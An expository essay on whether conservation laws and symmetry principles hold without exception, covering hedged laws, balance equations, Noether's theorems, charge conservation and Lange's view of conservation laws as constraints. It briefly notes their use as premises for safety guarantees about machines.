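# Conservation laws and symmetry principles as exceptionless constraints

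## What would it mean for a law of nature to hold without exceptions?

A conservation law is a statement that the total amount of some quantity, such as energy, momentum or electric charge, does not change in an isolated system. A symmetry, in physics, is a change that leaves the laws of nature the same. For example, an experiment obeys the same equations on Tuesday as on Monday, and still obeys them after someone rotates the whole apparatus. Most generalisations in science, including many in physics, hold only if nothing interferes. Conservation laws and symmetry principles look different because they seem to limit what any cause can do rather than describe a particular one. Philosophers disagree about whether any law has this standing, and physicists have at times been willing to give up even the conservation of energy. The answer also matters to people who build machines, since a limit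 that nothing can break would be a good basis for a safety argument.

A falling stone shows the difference between a rule that has exceptions and a law that has none. The textbook rule for the distance fallen is d = ½gt², where t is the time since release and g, the acceleration due to gravity, is about 9.8 metres per second squared. It gives 4.9 metres after one second and 19.6 after two. The rule fails in air, because an updraught slows the stone, a downdraught speeds it up, and even still air slows it a little. Energy is conserved in all these cases. A one-kilogram stone loses about 196 joules of gravitational energy when it falls 20 metres. In a vacuum, all 196 become energy of motion. In air, the stone might arrive with 180, while the other 16 go into stirring and warming the air and slightly warming the stone. If a gust pushes the stone downward, the stone gains the energy that the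 gust loses. Wind changes how the energy is divided between the stone and the air, but not the total.

### Hedged laws and strict laws

The rule for distance, at least as people usually state it, is a hedged law, meaning a generalisation that is true only if nothing interferes, where nobody has listed all the interfering factors. Philosophers mostly call these ceteris paribus laws, from the Latin for "other things being equal". A strict law is true without any unstated clause about interference.

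A hedge that names what it excludes is harmless, because one can write it into the law as an extra condition. A hedge causes trouble when nobody can list everything it excludes. *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example that birds can fly, other things being equal. We could exclude penguins, birds with broken wings, chicks, and birds caught in an oil slick, and there would still be more exceptions. In 1993 the philosopher Marc Lange set out a dilemma for such laws: the law is false without the hedge, but with it the law risks meaning only that birds fly except when they don't. Lange thinks that working scientists can escape the dilemma because they are trained to recognize which disturbances count. He illustrates failure to escape it with a runner who claims a four-minute mile and, after each slow race, adds a condition such as "except on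 this track".

Contrary to many philosophers, Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) argue in *Ceteris Paribus Lost* that the laws of fundamental physics are not hedged, and that the usual examples confuse a law with an application of it. One example is the rule that a heated metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in temperature. Lange had objected that this rule needs an endless list of exclusions, such as that nobody is hammering on the end of the bar and that no rigid casing grips four of its six sides. Earman and colleagues answer that the list is endless only in everyday language. In the vocabulary of physics, the single condition that no external stress acts on the bar's boundary covers all of it. They make the same argument about Kepler's rule that planets travel in ellipses, which is exactly true if the only force on the planet and the body it orbits is each other's gravity.

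They also deny that these rules are laws at all. A physicist derives Kepler's ellipses from the laws of motion and gravitation, plus the assumption that there are only two bodies. The rule for the falling stone needs the assumption that there is no air resistance. No law of nature forbids a third body or a breeze, so the hedge belongs to the assumptions, and the laws used in the derivation need no hedge. This fits how astronomers use Newton's theory. An astronomer who computes an orbit from gravity alone needs to know how large the other forces can get before the answer goes wrong. The theory supplies that figure, which it could not do if its laws were true only in the absence of other forces.

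*Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* (Earman and Roberts 1999) attributes to Carl Hempel the question of whether mechanics has the vocabulary to exclude every possible disturbance of a planet, including telekinetic, angelic or diabolic influences. Mechanics can do this because the F in Newton's second law, F = ma, stands for the total force on a body of mass m with acceleration a. If we state that the total force on the planet equals the gravitational pull of its partner, we therefore exclude any other influence on its motion.

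Earman and Roberts cite Einstein's equation for gravity and Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism as statements that contain no clause about interference. They claim only that these theories would supply strict laws if they were true, and a statement that is strict in form can still be false.

*Ceteris Paribus Lost* also argues that hedged laws cannot be tested. If the law is that, other things being equal, all Fs are Gs, then knowing that an object is an F does not tell us whether it is a G, or even how probable that is, because other things may not be equal. If someone can check that nothing interferes, that condition can be written into the law and the hedge is no longer needed. If nobody can, every prediction rests on an untestable assumption. This seems right for open-ended hedges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a milder kind, which requires only that other factors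 stay equal. A randomised trial can test a law with this kind of hedge even if nobody knows what the factors are, because random assignment gives both groups the same spread of them, apart from chance. Earman and colleagues would reply that such a trial confirms a precise statistical claim about one population, and that "other things being equal, Fs are Gs" adds nothing to that claim.

The philosopher Cartwright (1994), in *Fundamentalism vs the Patchwork of Laws*, takes the opposite view and reads F = ma itself as a hedged law. She borrows an example from Otto Neurath, in which the wind sweeps a banknote across a city square. Mechanics has no model that assigns a force to the wind's effect on the note, and she thinks only faith supports the belief that such a model exists in principle. In her view, the successes of mechanics show that it is true of the cases it can model, but not how far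 those cases extend.

Hoefer, in *For Fundamentalism*, objects that a hydrogen atom in a spectrometer is much the same as one floating in a living room, and that generalising requires far less than a worked model of every banknote. In a reply printed with Hoefer's chapter, Cartwright grants that a theory holds wherever its concepts capture every relevant feature of the situation, but doubts that they do so very often. They disagree about how far to trust an induction, and that disagreement extends to conservation laws. Someone who doubts that every gust acts on the banknote through a force can also doubt that every gust has an energy that the accounting will capture. Still, energy accounting requires less, since it uses totals and does not need a formula for the force at each moment.

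### Force laws, conservation laws and symmetry principles

A force law specifies the force that arises in particular circumstances. In Newton's law of gravitation, for instance, the pull between two bodies is Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. An equation of motion such as F = ma relates the total force on a body to its acceleration. Together, the two laws predict how bodies will move, given their starting positions and velocities and a complete list of forces. If the list leaves out a force, the prediction goes wrong.

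A conservation law rules out some outcomes without determining which of the others will occur. Suppose two billiard balls collide on a flat table and lose no energy to heat. Four numbers describe their velocities afterwards, two for each ball. Conservation of momentum supplies two equations and conservation of energy supplies a third, which leaves one number undetermined. Only the details of the contact between the balls determine it. However, a physicist can apply the conservation laws without knowing what the balls are made of.

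Symmetry principles constrain the equations that can serve as laws. The principle that the laws are the same at all times, for example, rules out any candidate law that depends on the date, whatever forces that law describes. Noether's theorem links symmetries of this kind to conservation laws in theories that meet its conditions.

### The balance equation

A conservation law is usually stated for an isolated system, meaning one that nothing outside disturbs. This condition looks very much like a hedge, because the law then seems to mean that energy stays the same if nothing interferes. And no ordinary system, such as a stone or a laboratory, is isolated.

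Physicists remove the difficulty by making a statement about every region, isolated or not:

rate of change of the amount inside = net inflow across the boundary + rate of creation inside,

where the rate of creation is zero. (Destruction counts as negative creation.) This is the balance equation, and a tank of water shows how it works. Twelve litres a minute enter the tank through a pipe and nine leave through a drain, so the tank gains three litres a minute. Then the wall cracks and one litre a minute leaks out. The claim "the tank gains three litres a minute" was a hedged one, and it is now false. The balance still holds: 12 − 9 − 1 = 2. Rain, evaporation and a neighbour with a bucket all move water across the boundary, so all of them already count towards the net inflow, and nobody has to list them in advance. An isolated system is simply the case in which the inflow happens to be zero.

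The inflow term accounts for outside interference, so the law's physical content is the claim that creation is zero. For water, that claim has exceptions, because an electric current can split water into hydrogen and oxygen inside the tank, and burning hydrogen makes new water. *Conservation as related to Continuity and Constancy* (Denker, 2002) gives a subatomic example in which a muon, a short-lived relative of the electron, enters a box and decays there. The number of muons in the box falls although none has left, but the electric charge still balances because the decay products carry the muon's charge.

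A quantity may also fail to balance because somebody has drawn up the accounts too narrowly. *Field Energy and Field Momentum*, in The Feynman Lectures on Physics, the textbook that grew out of Richard Feynman's courses at Caltech, works through the energy of the electromagnetic field. Switch on a lamp in a dark room and the room fills with field energy that was not there before. The equation for the field alone is

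−∂u/∂t = ∇·S + E·j,

where u is the field energy per unit volume, S is its rate of flow, and E·j is the rate at which the electric field E does work on moving charges, whose current density is j. The last term acts as a drain (or, in the lamp, as a source). Field energy therefore balances by itself only where the field does no work on matter, which is a hedge, though one that physics can state exactly. Count the energy of the matter as well and the term cancels, since matter gains what the field loses.

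The balance equation also has to hold for every region, however small, which makes it stronger than the claim that the total never changes. If the charge on one object faded away while an equal charge grew on another object across the room, with nothing passing between them, the total would stay constant, but a small region around the first object would lose charge without any outflow. The Feynman Lectures on Physics reject this "world-wide" sort of conservation because it conflicts with relativity. Observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time, so some would find moments when the charge was missing. The local equation for charge, ∂ρ/∂t + ∇·j = 0, where ρ is the charge per unit volume, holds for all observers. Denker adds the practical objection that if charge could vanish from a laboratory and turn up somewhere far away, nobody could ever check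 whether it was conserved.

Conservation also differs from constancy. No conservation law applies to light bulbs, but the number of working bulbs in a room stays about the same because people replace the dead ones. Charge is conserved, yet the amount in a region can rise and fall while obeying the balance equation at every moment.

### Four senses of "exceptionless"

"Exceptionless" has at least four senses when applied to a law, and a law can be exceptionless in one sense but not in another.

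A law of nature may hold without exceptions in the sense that nothing violates it at any place, time or energy scale. Whether it does depends only on what happens in the world.

A law may hold without exceptions in the sense that it needs no unstated clause. A conservation law written as a balance equation meets this standard better than one qualified only by the phrase "in an isolated system". If Earman and colleagues are right, Newton's law of gravitation meets it too, yet that law is not true everywhere, because general relativity corrects it where gravity is strong.

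A law that holds without exceptions may be one that would still have held if there had been additional forces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the sentence "All fruits in my basket are red", which can be true without exceptions or hidden clauses but would have been false if the owner had picked a green apple. On Lange's account, laws differ from such accidents by staying true under suppositions about how things might have gone, and strict laws stay true under a wider range of suppositions than hedged laws do. A conservation law might likewise be a coincidence, holding only because each existing force happens to obey it. It is a constraint if it would also have held for other kinds of force.

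Saying that a law holds without exceptions may also mean that people have enough evidence to rely on it. *Conservation of Energy*, a chapter of The Feynman Lectures on Physics, describes the law as having "no known exception" and as "exact so far as we know". Those qualifications are appropriate because the evidence is limited to the tests people have made and the precision they achieved. That is enough for many purposes. A violation of one part in a trillion would show that the law is not true everywhere, but bridge builders would not need to change their designs.

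### Why guarantees need such premises

In safety work, a guarantee is a proof that a system will not do a specified thing as long as certain premises hold. It covers every behaviour the premises allow, including behaviours nobody thought of, whereas a test covers only what somebody tried. But a guarantee is only as reliable as its premises, and premises about machines are usually hedged. For example, a lift's brake will hold unless there is oil on the drum, the spring has rusted or someone has tampered with it. The complaint that Earman and colleagues make about hedged laws applies here too, because such a premise implies nothing about a particular lift today unless someone can check that nothing is interfering. A premise that no interference could break would therefore be very useful, especially for systems such as advanced AI, whose behaviour nobody can list in advance. Energy conservation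 looks like a candidate. If a sealed box contains 50 kilojoules of releasable energy, it can do at most 50 kilojoules of work on its surroundings, whatever software it runs and however someone has tampered with that software. However, this limit applies only while no energy enters the box, so it no longer holds once someone plugs the box in.

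## What does Noether's theorem prove, and under what conditions?

Noether's theorem is the usual way to derive a conservation law from a symmetry. Emmy Noether proved it in *Invariant Variation Problems* (1918), which contains two theorems, and "Noether's theorem" usually means the first. It applies to systems whose equations of motion come from an action, and it gives a conserved quantity for each continuous symmetry of that action. The conserved quantity is energy for shifts in time, momentum for shifts in space, and angular momentum for rotations. The proof takes only a few lines, and each condition on the theorem corresponds to a step in it.

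### The Lagrangian and the action

The Lagrangian, L, is a function of a system's position and velocity, and sometimes of the time as well. For a particle in ordinary mechanics it is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, L = ½mv² − V(x), where x is the position, v the velocity and V the potential energy. The action is the sum of L over a whole history of the particle:

S = ∫ L dt.

Every imaginable history of the particle has an action, including those it could never follow. Among histories with the same start and finish, the actual one makes the action stationary, which means that a small change in the history leaves the action almost the same.

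Suppose someone throws a one-kilogram stone straight up and catches it two seconds later. The stone rises 4.9 metres, and the action of this history is about −32.0 joule-seconds. For an imaginary history of the same duration that peaks a metre higher or lower, the action is about −30.7, a difference of 1.3. If the peak is ten centimetres off, the difference is about 0.013. So an error a tenth as large changes the action by a hundredth as much. Around any history that the stone could not follow, some small changes would alter the action in proportion to their size.

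If the action is stationary under every small change, the particle obeys the Euler–Lagrange equation:

dp/dt = ∂L/∂x, where p = ∂L/∂v.

Here ∂L/∂x is the rate at which L changes with position while v and t stay fixed, and ∂L/∂v is the corresponding rate for velocity. For the particle above, p is mv and ∂L/∂x is the force, so the equation is Newton's second law.

### From a symmetry to a constant

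Take any history x(t) and displace it slightly, so that the position at each time becomes x + εξ. The number ε is small and fixed, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) specifies the displacement at each moment. To first order, L changes by ε times

(∂L/∂x)ξ + p(dξ/dt) = (∂L/∂x − dp/dt)ξ + d(pξ)/dt.

The equality is just the product rule. Now suppose that the displacement is a symmetry of the action. In the simplest case L does not change at all. The proof also works if L changes by ε times df/dt, for some function f, because the integral of df/dt depends only on the two ends of the history (physicists call it a boundary term) and has no effect on which history is stationary. Setting the two expressions for the change equal gives

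(∂L/∂x − dp/dt)ξ + d(pξ − f)/dt = 0.

This holds for every history, as Leone and Gourieux (2014) stress in *Classical Noether's theory with application to the linearly damped particle*. On an actual history, the Euler–Lagrange equation makes the first bracket zero, so pξ − f is constant in time, which is Noether's first theorem for one particle.

To get energy, run the whole motion slightly early, so that x(t) becomes x(t + ε). The displacement is then ξ = v. If L does not depend explicitly on the time, its value at each moment is simply replaced by its value a moment later, so f = L. The constant is

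pv − L = mv² − ½mv² + V = ½mv² + V,

the kinetic plus the potential energy.

Total momentum is conserved for two bodies on a line if their potential energy depends only on the distance between them. Moving both by the same amount leaves L unchanged, so ξ = 1 for each body and f = 0. With more than one coordinate, pξ becomes a sum, and the constant is m₁v₁ + m₂v₂. Moving only one body would change the distance, so neither body's momentum is constant by itself.

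Angular momentum is conserved for a particle moving in a plane if its potential energy depends only on its distance from a centre. A rotation about the centre through a small angle ε changes x by −εy and y by εx. This leaves the Lagrangian L unchanged, so Noether's theorem implies that m(xv_y − yv_x), the angular momentum about the centre, is constant.

Maudlin, Okon and Sudarsky (2019), in *On the Status of Conservation Laws in Physics*, call conserved quantities "mathematical shadows" of the Lagrangian's symmetries. On this account, energy is not a kind of stuff. They give the example of two icy asteroids of mass m that collide at relative speed V and stick together. An observer riding on the first asteroid finds that all the initial kinetic energy, ½mV², belonged to the second, and that half of it melts ice while half remains as motion. An observer on the second asteroid finds that all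 the initial kinetic energy belonged to the first. Both agree that ¼mV² melted the ice, and each finds that the total stays constant. Each unaccelerated observer has a different time shift, and therefore a different conserved energy. So a conservation law fixes a total relative to some observer, and using it doesn't require settling which asteroid the energy "really" came from.

### Where the proof can fail

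The derivation starts from an action, and some equations in physics have none. Brown (2020), in *Do symmetries "explain" conservation laws?*, cites Fourier's equation for heat conduction and, in most cases, the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. Eugene Wigner's imaginary mechanics, in which force is proportional to velocity, also has no action, and it has no conserved energy even though its laws don't change over time. Whether a theory has an action can also depend on how it is written. Maxwell's equations have no action of the standard kind in terms of the electric and magnetic fields, but they have one in terms of potentials, from which the fields can be calculated.

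A theory without an action may still have conservation laws, although Noether's theorem does not apply to it. Fourier's heat equation, for example, is a balance equation, since the heat in any stretch of a rod changes only by what flows through its ends.

The symmetry must also be continuous, because the proof depends on arbitrarily small transformations. A rotation can be made as small as we like, but a mirror reflection cannot, so the first theorem yields no conserved quantity from it.

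The symmetry must belong to the action, not just to the equations of motion, and this is the condition people most easily overlook. For example, if x(t) is a possible motion of a weight on a frictionless spring, so is 2x(t), which has twice the swing. Doubling therefore leaves the equation of motion the same. But the Lagrangian contains the squares of position and velocity, so doubling multiplies the action by four, and the theorem gives no conserved quantity.

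Noether's 1918 version required the action to stay exactly the same. According to Brown, Erich Bessel-Hagen extended it in 1921 to allow a boundary term, an idea he owed to Noether. The wider version covers a change to the viewpoint of someone on a steadily moving train. For a free particle, this adds εt to the position, and L then changes by εmv, which is ε times the rate of change of mx. The conserved quantity is mvt − mx, so x − vt, the particle's position at time zero, never changes.

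In a theory of fields, which have a value at every point of space, the theorem gives a balance equation. Deriving a constant total from that equation also requires assuming that nothing flows out at the edges. A limit on the energy in a sealed box requires the same assumption.

### The damped oscillator

Friction looks like a counterexample. A weight of mass m hangs on a spring of stiffness k and moves through air that resists it in proportion to its speed, so that

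ma = −bv − kx,

where a is the acceleration and b measures the resistance. Nothing in this equation depends on the date, so a shift in time leaves it the same. Yet the weight's mechanical energy, ½mv² + ½kx², falls at the rate bv².

The equation does come from an action. Its Lagrangian, which physicists associate with Harry Bateman, Piero Caldirola and Kanai, is

L = exp(bt/m) (½mv² − ½kx²).

The exponential factor grows with time, so this Lagrangian depends explicitly on time. Shifting the motion earlier in time multiplies the action by a constant, much as doubling the swing did for the frictionless spring. This leaves the equation of motion unchanged but does not meet the theorem's condition. Leone and Gourieux note that a time shift is never a Noether symmetry of a Lagrangian of this form, whatever the potential energy.

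A second change can cancel the first. Run the motion early by ε and also enlarge it by the factor 1 + εb/2m. The displacement is then ξ = v + bx/2m. The enlargement makes up for the exponential factor, so L at each moment again takes the value it would have had a moment later, and f = L as before. The constant pξ − L is

Q = exp(bt/m) (½mv² + ½kx² + ½bxv).

One can check this by differentiating Q and substituting the equation of motion, whereupon all the terms cancel.

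Q reduces to the energy if b is zero, but is otherwise a different quantity. Suppose someone releases a one-kilogram weight from rest ten centimetres from its resting point, with k equal to 100 newtons per metre and b equal to 0.2 kilograms per second. Initially, the energy and Q are both 0.5 joules. Five seconds later, the exponential factor has grown to about 2.72 and Q is still 0.5 joules, but the mechanical energy is only about 0.18 joules because the rest has gone into the air, as it did with the falling stone.

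The drag term bv represents the combined effect of many collisions with air molecules, whose positions and velocities do not appear in the equation. In a model that included every molecule, and whose forces came from a potential energy that did not depend explicitly on time, a time shift would be a symmetry of the action, so total energy would be conserved. The damped equation is a hedged law because it holds only while the air stays still and keeps the same density.

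The conservation of Q is conditional in the same way. If someone nudges the weight, Q generally jumps, and nothing else loses a matching amount of Q. By contrast, any energy the nudge adds comes from the person's muscles. A conserved quantity derived using Noether's theorem can therefore fail to limit interference if the action it was derived from leaves that interference out.

Leone and Gourieux consider a particle that moves around a centre of force through a resisting medium. The action is exactly symmetric under rotation, but the corresponding constant is the angular momentum multiplied by the same growing exponential. The ordinary angular momentum therefore decays exponentially, so a symmetry of the action does not guarantee that the quantity usually associated with it is conserved.

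Constants of this sort also require quite specific conditions. Leone and Gourieux looked for the potential energies that allow any such symmetry in one dimension, considering only transformations that depend on position and time, not velocity. Apart from potentials no more complicated than a spring's, they found only a logarithm and two further families that need an extra term matched to the strength of the friction. *Geometric classification of Noether invariants of the Time-Dependent damped Duffing Oscillator* (2026) treats a spring with a cubic term in its restoring force, and derives a constant that exists only if the linear stiffness is exactly 2γ²/9 for unit mass, where γ is the rate of friction. The paper presents this as a new invariant, but Leone and Gourieux's 2014 result gives the same condition for a fourth-power potential.

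Some constant always exists, at least over short stretches of a motion, because one can calculate the starting position and velocity from the present ones. For a free particle, for example, x − vt is the starting position, which stays constant. Energy is useful not only because it is constant but also because the energies of separate bodies add up, and what one body loses another gains. Noether's theorem does not by itself guarantee these additional properties, which depend on the action used.

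### The converse

If symmetries lead to constants, do constants lead back to symmetries? For one particle they do, and the method is simple. Let C be some function of position, velocity and time that stays constant on every actual motion under a force F. On an arbitrary history its rate of change must then be (∂C/∂v)(a − F/m), since this rate depends linearly on a and vanishes whenever a = F/m. Comparing this with the identity in the proof above gives

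ξ = (1/m) ∂C/∂v.

If C is the energy, then ξ = v, which is the time shift again. If C is the momentum, then ξ = 1, which is the shift in space. Leone and Gourieux give the general formula.

Noether's own converse of 1918 was weaker than this. Brown explains that Noether derived the symmetry from the identity that holds for all histories, rather than from the fact that something stays constant on actual histories. Luis Martínez Alonso in 1979, and independently Peter Olver in 1986, proved the stronger result for a broad class of theories: symmetries of a given action and conservation laws correspond one to one, but only after both are sorted into equivalence classes.

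The sorting is needed because different-looking transformations can have the same effect. For a free particle, one can add ε to the clock reading and leave the position alone, or leave the clock alone and change the position by −εv. Brown gives a third option, which changes the position by −2xε/t and the clock reading by (1 − 2x/vt)ε. All three displace the particle by −εv at a given clock reading, and all three yield kinetic energy as the conserved quantity. Different-looking expressions can also count as the same conserved quantity. For a free particle, ½v² and ½v² + a do, because the acceleration a is zero on every actual motion.

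Brown concludes from these examples that it is misleading to regard energy conservation as intrinsically linked to the uniformity of time. This seems a little strong, since the alternatives are equivalent to the time shift by the theorem's own standard, and he grants that only the ordinary time shift has a straightforward meaning as something one could do to an isolated system. The electromagnetic field in empty space is a better example. Its equations can come from more than one action, and Brown cites actions for which the symmetry paired with energy is a rotation of the electric and magnetic fields into each other. The pairing of energy with time therefore depends on the choice of action, and experiments on the motion alone cannot settle that choice. The mathematics leaves open whether symmetries nevertheless explain conservation laws.

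### Electric charge

Charge conservation does not come from any shift or rotation in space and time. Physicists represent charged matter by a complex field ψ, which has a size and a phase at every point. The phase is an angle, and nothing observable changes if someone turns it by the same amount θ everywhere, replacing ψ with ψ exp(iθ). This is a global phase symmetry. Brading and Brown (2000), in *Noether's Theorems and Gauge Symmetries*, apply the first theorem to it and obtain the current

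j^μ = i(ψ*∂^μψ − ψ∂^μψ*),

where ψ* is the complex conjugate of ψ and ∂^μ stands for the rate of change in time or in one of the three directions of space. The time component of j is the density of the conserved quantity and the other three describe its flow. If ψ obeys its equation of motion, the density and the flow satisfy the balance equation. That proves that something is conserved, but does not identify it as electric charge. Quigg (2019), in *Colloquium*, thinks that we can be certain of this only after introducing a more demanding symmetry that brings in electromagnetism itself.

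The more demanding symmetry allows θ to vary across space and time. The rates of change of ψ then pick up extra terms, which would break the symmetry if ψ were the only field. The action stays the same if it also contains a potential A_μ that changes by ∂_μθ and cancels these terms. This combined change of ψ and A_μ is a local gauge symmetry, and A_μ determines the electric and magnetic fields.

Noether's second theorem concerns symmetries of this kind, which depend on an arbitrary function and not on a few fixed numbers. Instead of a new constant, it gives a relation among the equations of motion themselves. Let N^μ be the expression that Maxwell's equations set to zero, and let R be the combination of matter equations that multiplies θ when the phase changes. Under a small local change, the action changes by

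∫ (Rθ + N^μ ∂_μθ) d⁴x = ∫ (R − ∂_μN^μ) θ d⁴x,

where the integral covers space and time, repeated indices indicate a sum, and θ vanishes at the edges. The change must be zero for every choice of θ. Someone could pick a θ that is zero except near a single point, so R must equal ∂_μN^μ at each point, whether or not any equation of motion holds. Now suppose that Maxwell's equations do hold. Then N^μ is zero everywhere, and so R is zero too. But R is, up to a sign, the rate at which charge is created. Brading and Brown draw attention to what the argument leaves out, namely the equation of motion for matter. With a global symmetry alone, the balance equation for charge required it.

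One can get the same result from Maxwell's equations without mentioning symmetry. Two of them are

∇·E = ρ/ε₀ and ∇×B = μ₀j + μ₀ε₀ ∂E/∂t,

where E and B are the electric and magnetic fields, ρ is the charge density, j is now the electric current density, and μ₀ and ε₀ are constants. The divergence of a curl is always zero, so taking the divergence of the second equation gives 0 = ∇·j + ε₀ ∂(∇·E)/∂t. Substituting the first equation gives

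∂ρ/∂t + ∇·j = 0,

which is the balance equation for charge. If charge vanished from inside a box without crossing the walls, no electric and magnetic fields whatever could satisfy Maxwell's equations there.

One can write a consistent equation for a damped oscillator, in which a weight loses energy to air that the model leaves out, but one cannot do the same for charge and keep Maxwell's equations. De Haro (2021) writes in *Noether's Theorems and Energy in General Relativity* that gauge symmetry implies that the electromagnetic field can be coupled only to a conserved current. A model that omits some of the charged matter in a region will contradict the field equations as soon as charge passes between the matter it includes and the matter it omits. Hermann Weyl tried to derive charge conservation from a gauge symmetry in 1918, independently of Noether, and Brading and Brown show that his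 method was an instance of her second theorem.

The derivation is only as secure as Maxwell's equations. Quigg observes that those equations were built to accommodate the conservation of charge, so citing the derivation as separate evidence that charge is conserved would be circular. That evidence has to come from experiments. But the derivation does extend the law to charges of any kind, because it assumes nothing about what they are made of or what other forces act on them. Any undiscovered charged particle would also have to obey the balance equation, provided that Maxwell's equations hold exactly for the field it produces.

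## Do conservation laws limit the forces there could be, or only summarise the forces there are?

If Maxwell's equations hold, charge conservation extends to particles that nobody has discovered. It is less clear whether energy conservation extends to undiscovered forces. Gravity and electric forces both conserve energy, but they might do so for one shared reason or for separate ones. Lange (2011), in *Conservation Laws in Scientific Explanations*, calls energy conservation a constraint if it limits the kinds of force there could have been, and a coincidence if each force conserves energy because of its own force law. If it is a coincidence, the general law only summarises the forces there happen to be. Lange (2012), in *There sweep great general principles which all the laws seem to follow*, compares a coincidence to two friends who are both in Chicago on the same day, although they did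 not plan to meet and are not attending the same convention.

### Archimedes' principle, derived twice

Archimedes' principle is that a fluid pushes a submerged body upward with a force equal to the weight of the fluid the body displaces. Lange derives it in two ways for a frictionless, incompressible fluid at rest.

One derivation starts from pressure. Take a small cube of fluid with sides of length s, whose base is at height z. The fluid below pushes it up with force s²P(z) and the fluid above pushes it down with force s²P(z + s), where P is the pressure. Gravity pulls it down with force s³ρg, where ρ is the fluid's density. The cube is not accelerating, so by Newton's second law these forces balance. Dividing by s³ and letting s shrink to zero gives

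dP/dz = −ρg.

When an upright cylinder of height h, with ends of area A, is submerged in a fluid of density ρ, the pressure on its bottom exceeds the pressure on its top by ρgh, so the fluid pushes it up with a net force of Aρgh. The cylinder displaces a volume Ah of fluid, which weighs Aρgh. For a one-litre cylinder in water, the force and the weight are both about 9.8 newtons.

The other derivation starts from energy and never mentions pressure. Someone slowly raises the body by a distance d, using a force F that is just large enough, and so does work Fd. The body has mass M_b and gains gravitational energy M_b gd. Fluid flows into the space the body leaves. In effect, the body trades places with a parcel of fluid of the same size and shape, which has mass M_p, descends by d and loses energy M_p gd. By energy conservation,

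Fd = M_b gd − M_p gd, so F = M_b g − M_p g.

Without the fluid, lifting the body would take a force of M_b g. The fluid must therefore supply M_p g, the weight of the displaced parcel. A three-kilogram body with a volume of one litre takes 29.4 newtons to lift in air and 19.6 newtons to lift underwater.

The energy derivation leaves out the cause of the upward force, which is that fluid molecules hit the bottom of the body harder than the top. However, the pressure derivation makes the result look like a coincidence. The height h comes from the pressure difference, A from the area of the ends and ρg from the pressure gradient, and their product happens to equal the weight of the displaced fluid. In the energy derivation, that weight appears as a single quantity from the start because the displaced parcel of fluid moves down as the body rises.

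Lange raises a difficulty for the idea that the general law of energy conservation explains Archimedes' principle. The derivation seems to need only the fact that gravity conserves energy. If the general law is just a list (gravity conserves energy, magnetic forces conserve energy, and so on), then most of the list is irrelevant to a body in water. Adding irrelevant premises does not improve an explanation. For example, Coulomb's law gives the electric force between two charges, and nobody would add Newton's law of gravitation to explain that force. So the general law can explain Archimedes' principle only if it is more than a list.

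### A force that stirs still water

The pressure derivation assumed that still fluid stays still. Lange imagines an additional force that would set any fluid circulating without outside influence, pulling some parcels down from the top and pushing others up from the bottom. Newton's second law allows such a force, since it requires only that the parcels accelerate accordingly. Energy conservation forbids it, unless the force draws on its own store of energy. The parcels would gain kinetic energy, but their total gravitational energy would stay the same, because the rising parcels would gain as much as the sinking ones lost.

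No actual force stirs the fluid in this way. If energy conservation is a coincidence, the explanation is a list of separate facts. The law of gravitation explains why gravity does not stir the fluid, the law of electric forces explains why they do not, and so on for every force that acts on the fluid. If energy conservation is a constraint, no force could have stirred the fluid, and the list leaves out the reason. That reason would also explain why a loop of chain hung over a block does not start turning by itself, even though the forces on the chain might be different. Simon Stevin used this fact about the chain in 1586 to derive the law of the inclined plane.

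Lange compares the inventory to a mistaken account of two criminal sentences. In separate trials, two judges each give more than five years for possessing 100 kilograms of marijuana. If a statute sets a five-year minimum for that crime, the statute explains why both sentences are so long, and it would be wrong to explain this by describing how each judge weighed the facts.

### The test

Lange proposes testing whether energy would still have been conserved if additional kinds of force had acted together with the actual ones. If so, energy conservation is a constraint. If conservation is a coincidence, energy might or might not have been conserved, depending on the laws of the additional forces.

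Asking whether energy would still be conserved if there were an additional kind of force resembles the test that separates a law from an accident, such as the fruits in a basket all being red. But that test supposes only physically possible events, such as someone picking a green apple. An additional kind of force is physically impossible, because the actual laws fix which kinds there are. Lange calls a supposition that contradicts the laws of nature a counterlegal. Even if energy conservation were a coincidence, it would follow from the laws of nature alone, so it would not be an accident. If it were a constraint, it would be necessary in a stronger sense than the force laws are.

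Lange defines this stronger sense using what he calls stable sets. A set of truths that includes all their logical consequences is stable if every member would still have been true under any supposition logically consistent with the whole set. The laws of nature, taken together, form a stable set. A smaller set that leaves out the force laws might also be stable, and energy conservation is a constraint if it belongs to such a set.

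Lange proves that of any two stable sets, one must contain the other. Suppose instead that stable set A contains a truth t that stable set B lacks, and B contains a truth s that A lacks. Each set is consistent with at least one of s and t being false. If at least one had been false, t would still have been true because A is stable, so s would have been false. But s would also still have been true because B is stable, which is a contradiction. Stable sets are therefore nested, and the truths in a smaller set have a stronger kind of necessity.

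It may seem idle to ask what would follow from something physically impossible, but physicists sometimes do it. J. Willard Gibbs derived the increase in entropy when two ideal gases mix at the same temperature and pressure by imagining two membranes, each of which lets only one of the gases through. If the gases have N_A and N_B molecules, start in volumes V_A and V_B and end up sharing the total volume V, the increase is

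ΔS = N_A k ln(V/V_A) + N_B k ln(V/V_B),

where k is Boltzmann's constant. For most pairs of gases, no possible material would make such membranes. Max Planck argued in 1891 that so basic a result could not depend on whether a suitable membrane was available. Lange concludes that Planck was treating the laws of thermodynamics as constraints, which would have held whatever materials the force laws allowed.

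In *Explanations by Constraint*, Lange (2023) says what would make energy conservation a constraint and leaves it to science to determine whether it is one. He reports that physicists often take it to be one, and quotes Eugene Wigner, who thought that conservation laws derived from symmetries of space and time hold regardless of any particular theory of a force. Lange suggests that energy conservation could come from a symmetry principle, perhaps itself a law about other laws, together with a requirement that every force fit the Hamiltonian framework. He is less sure about other conservation laws, and thinks the conservation of baryon number, which would keep protons from decaying, may be a coincidence.

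Lange holds that constraints also occur outside physics. When two sounds in a language merge completely, later speakers cannot separate them again by linguistic means, because children learn from current speech, which no longer shows which words had which sound. This holds whatever causes languages to change, so we don't need to identify those causes to know that none of them will undo a merger. The example makes the idea of a constraint easier to grasp, but nobody has an equally plain reason why every possible force would have to conserve energy.

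### Could a conservation law be a constraint at all?

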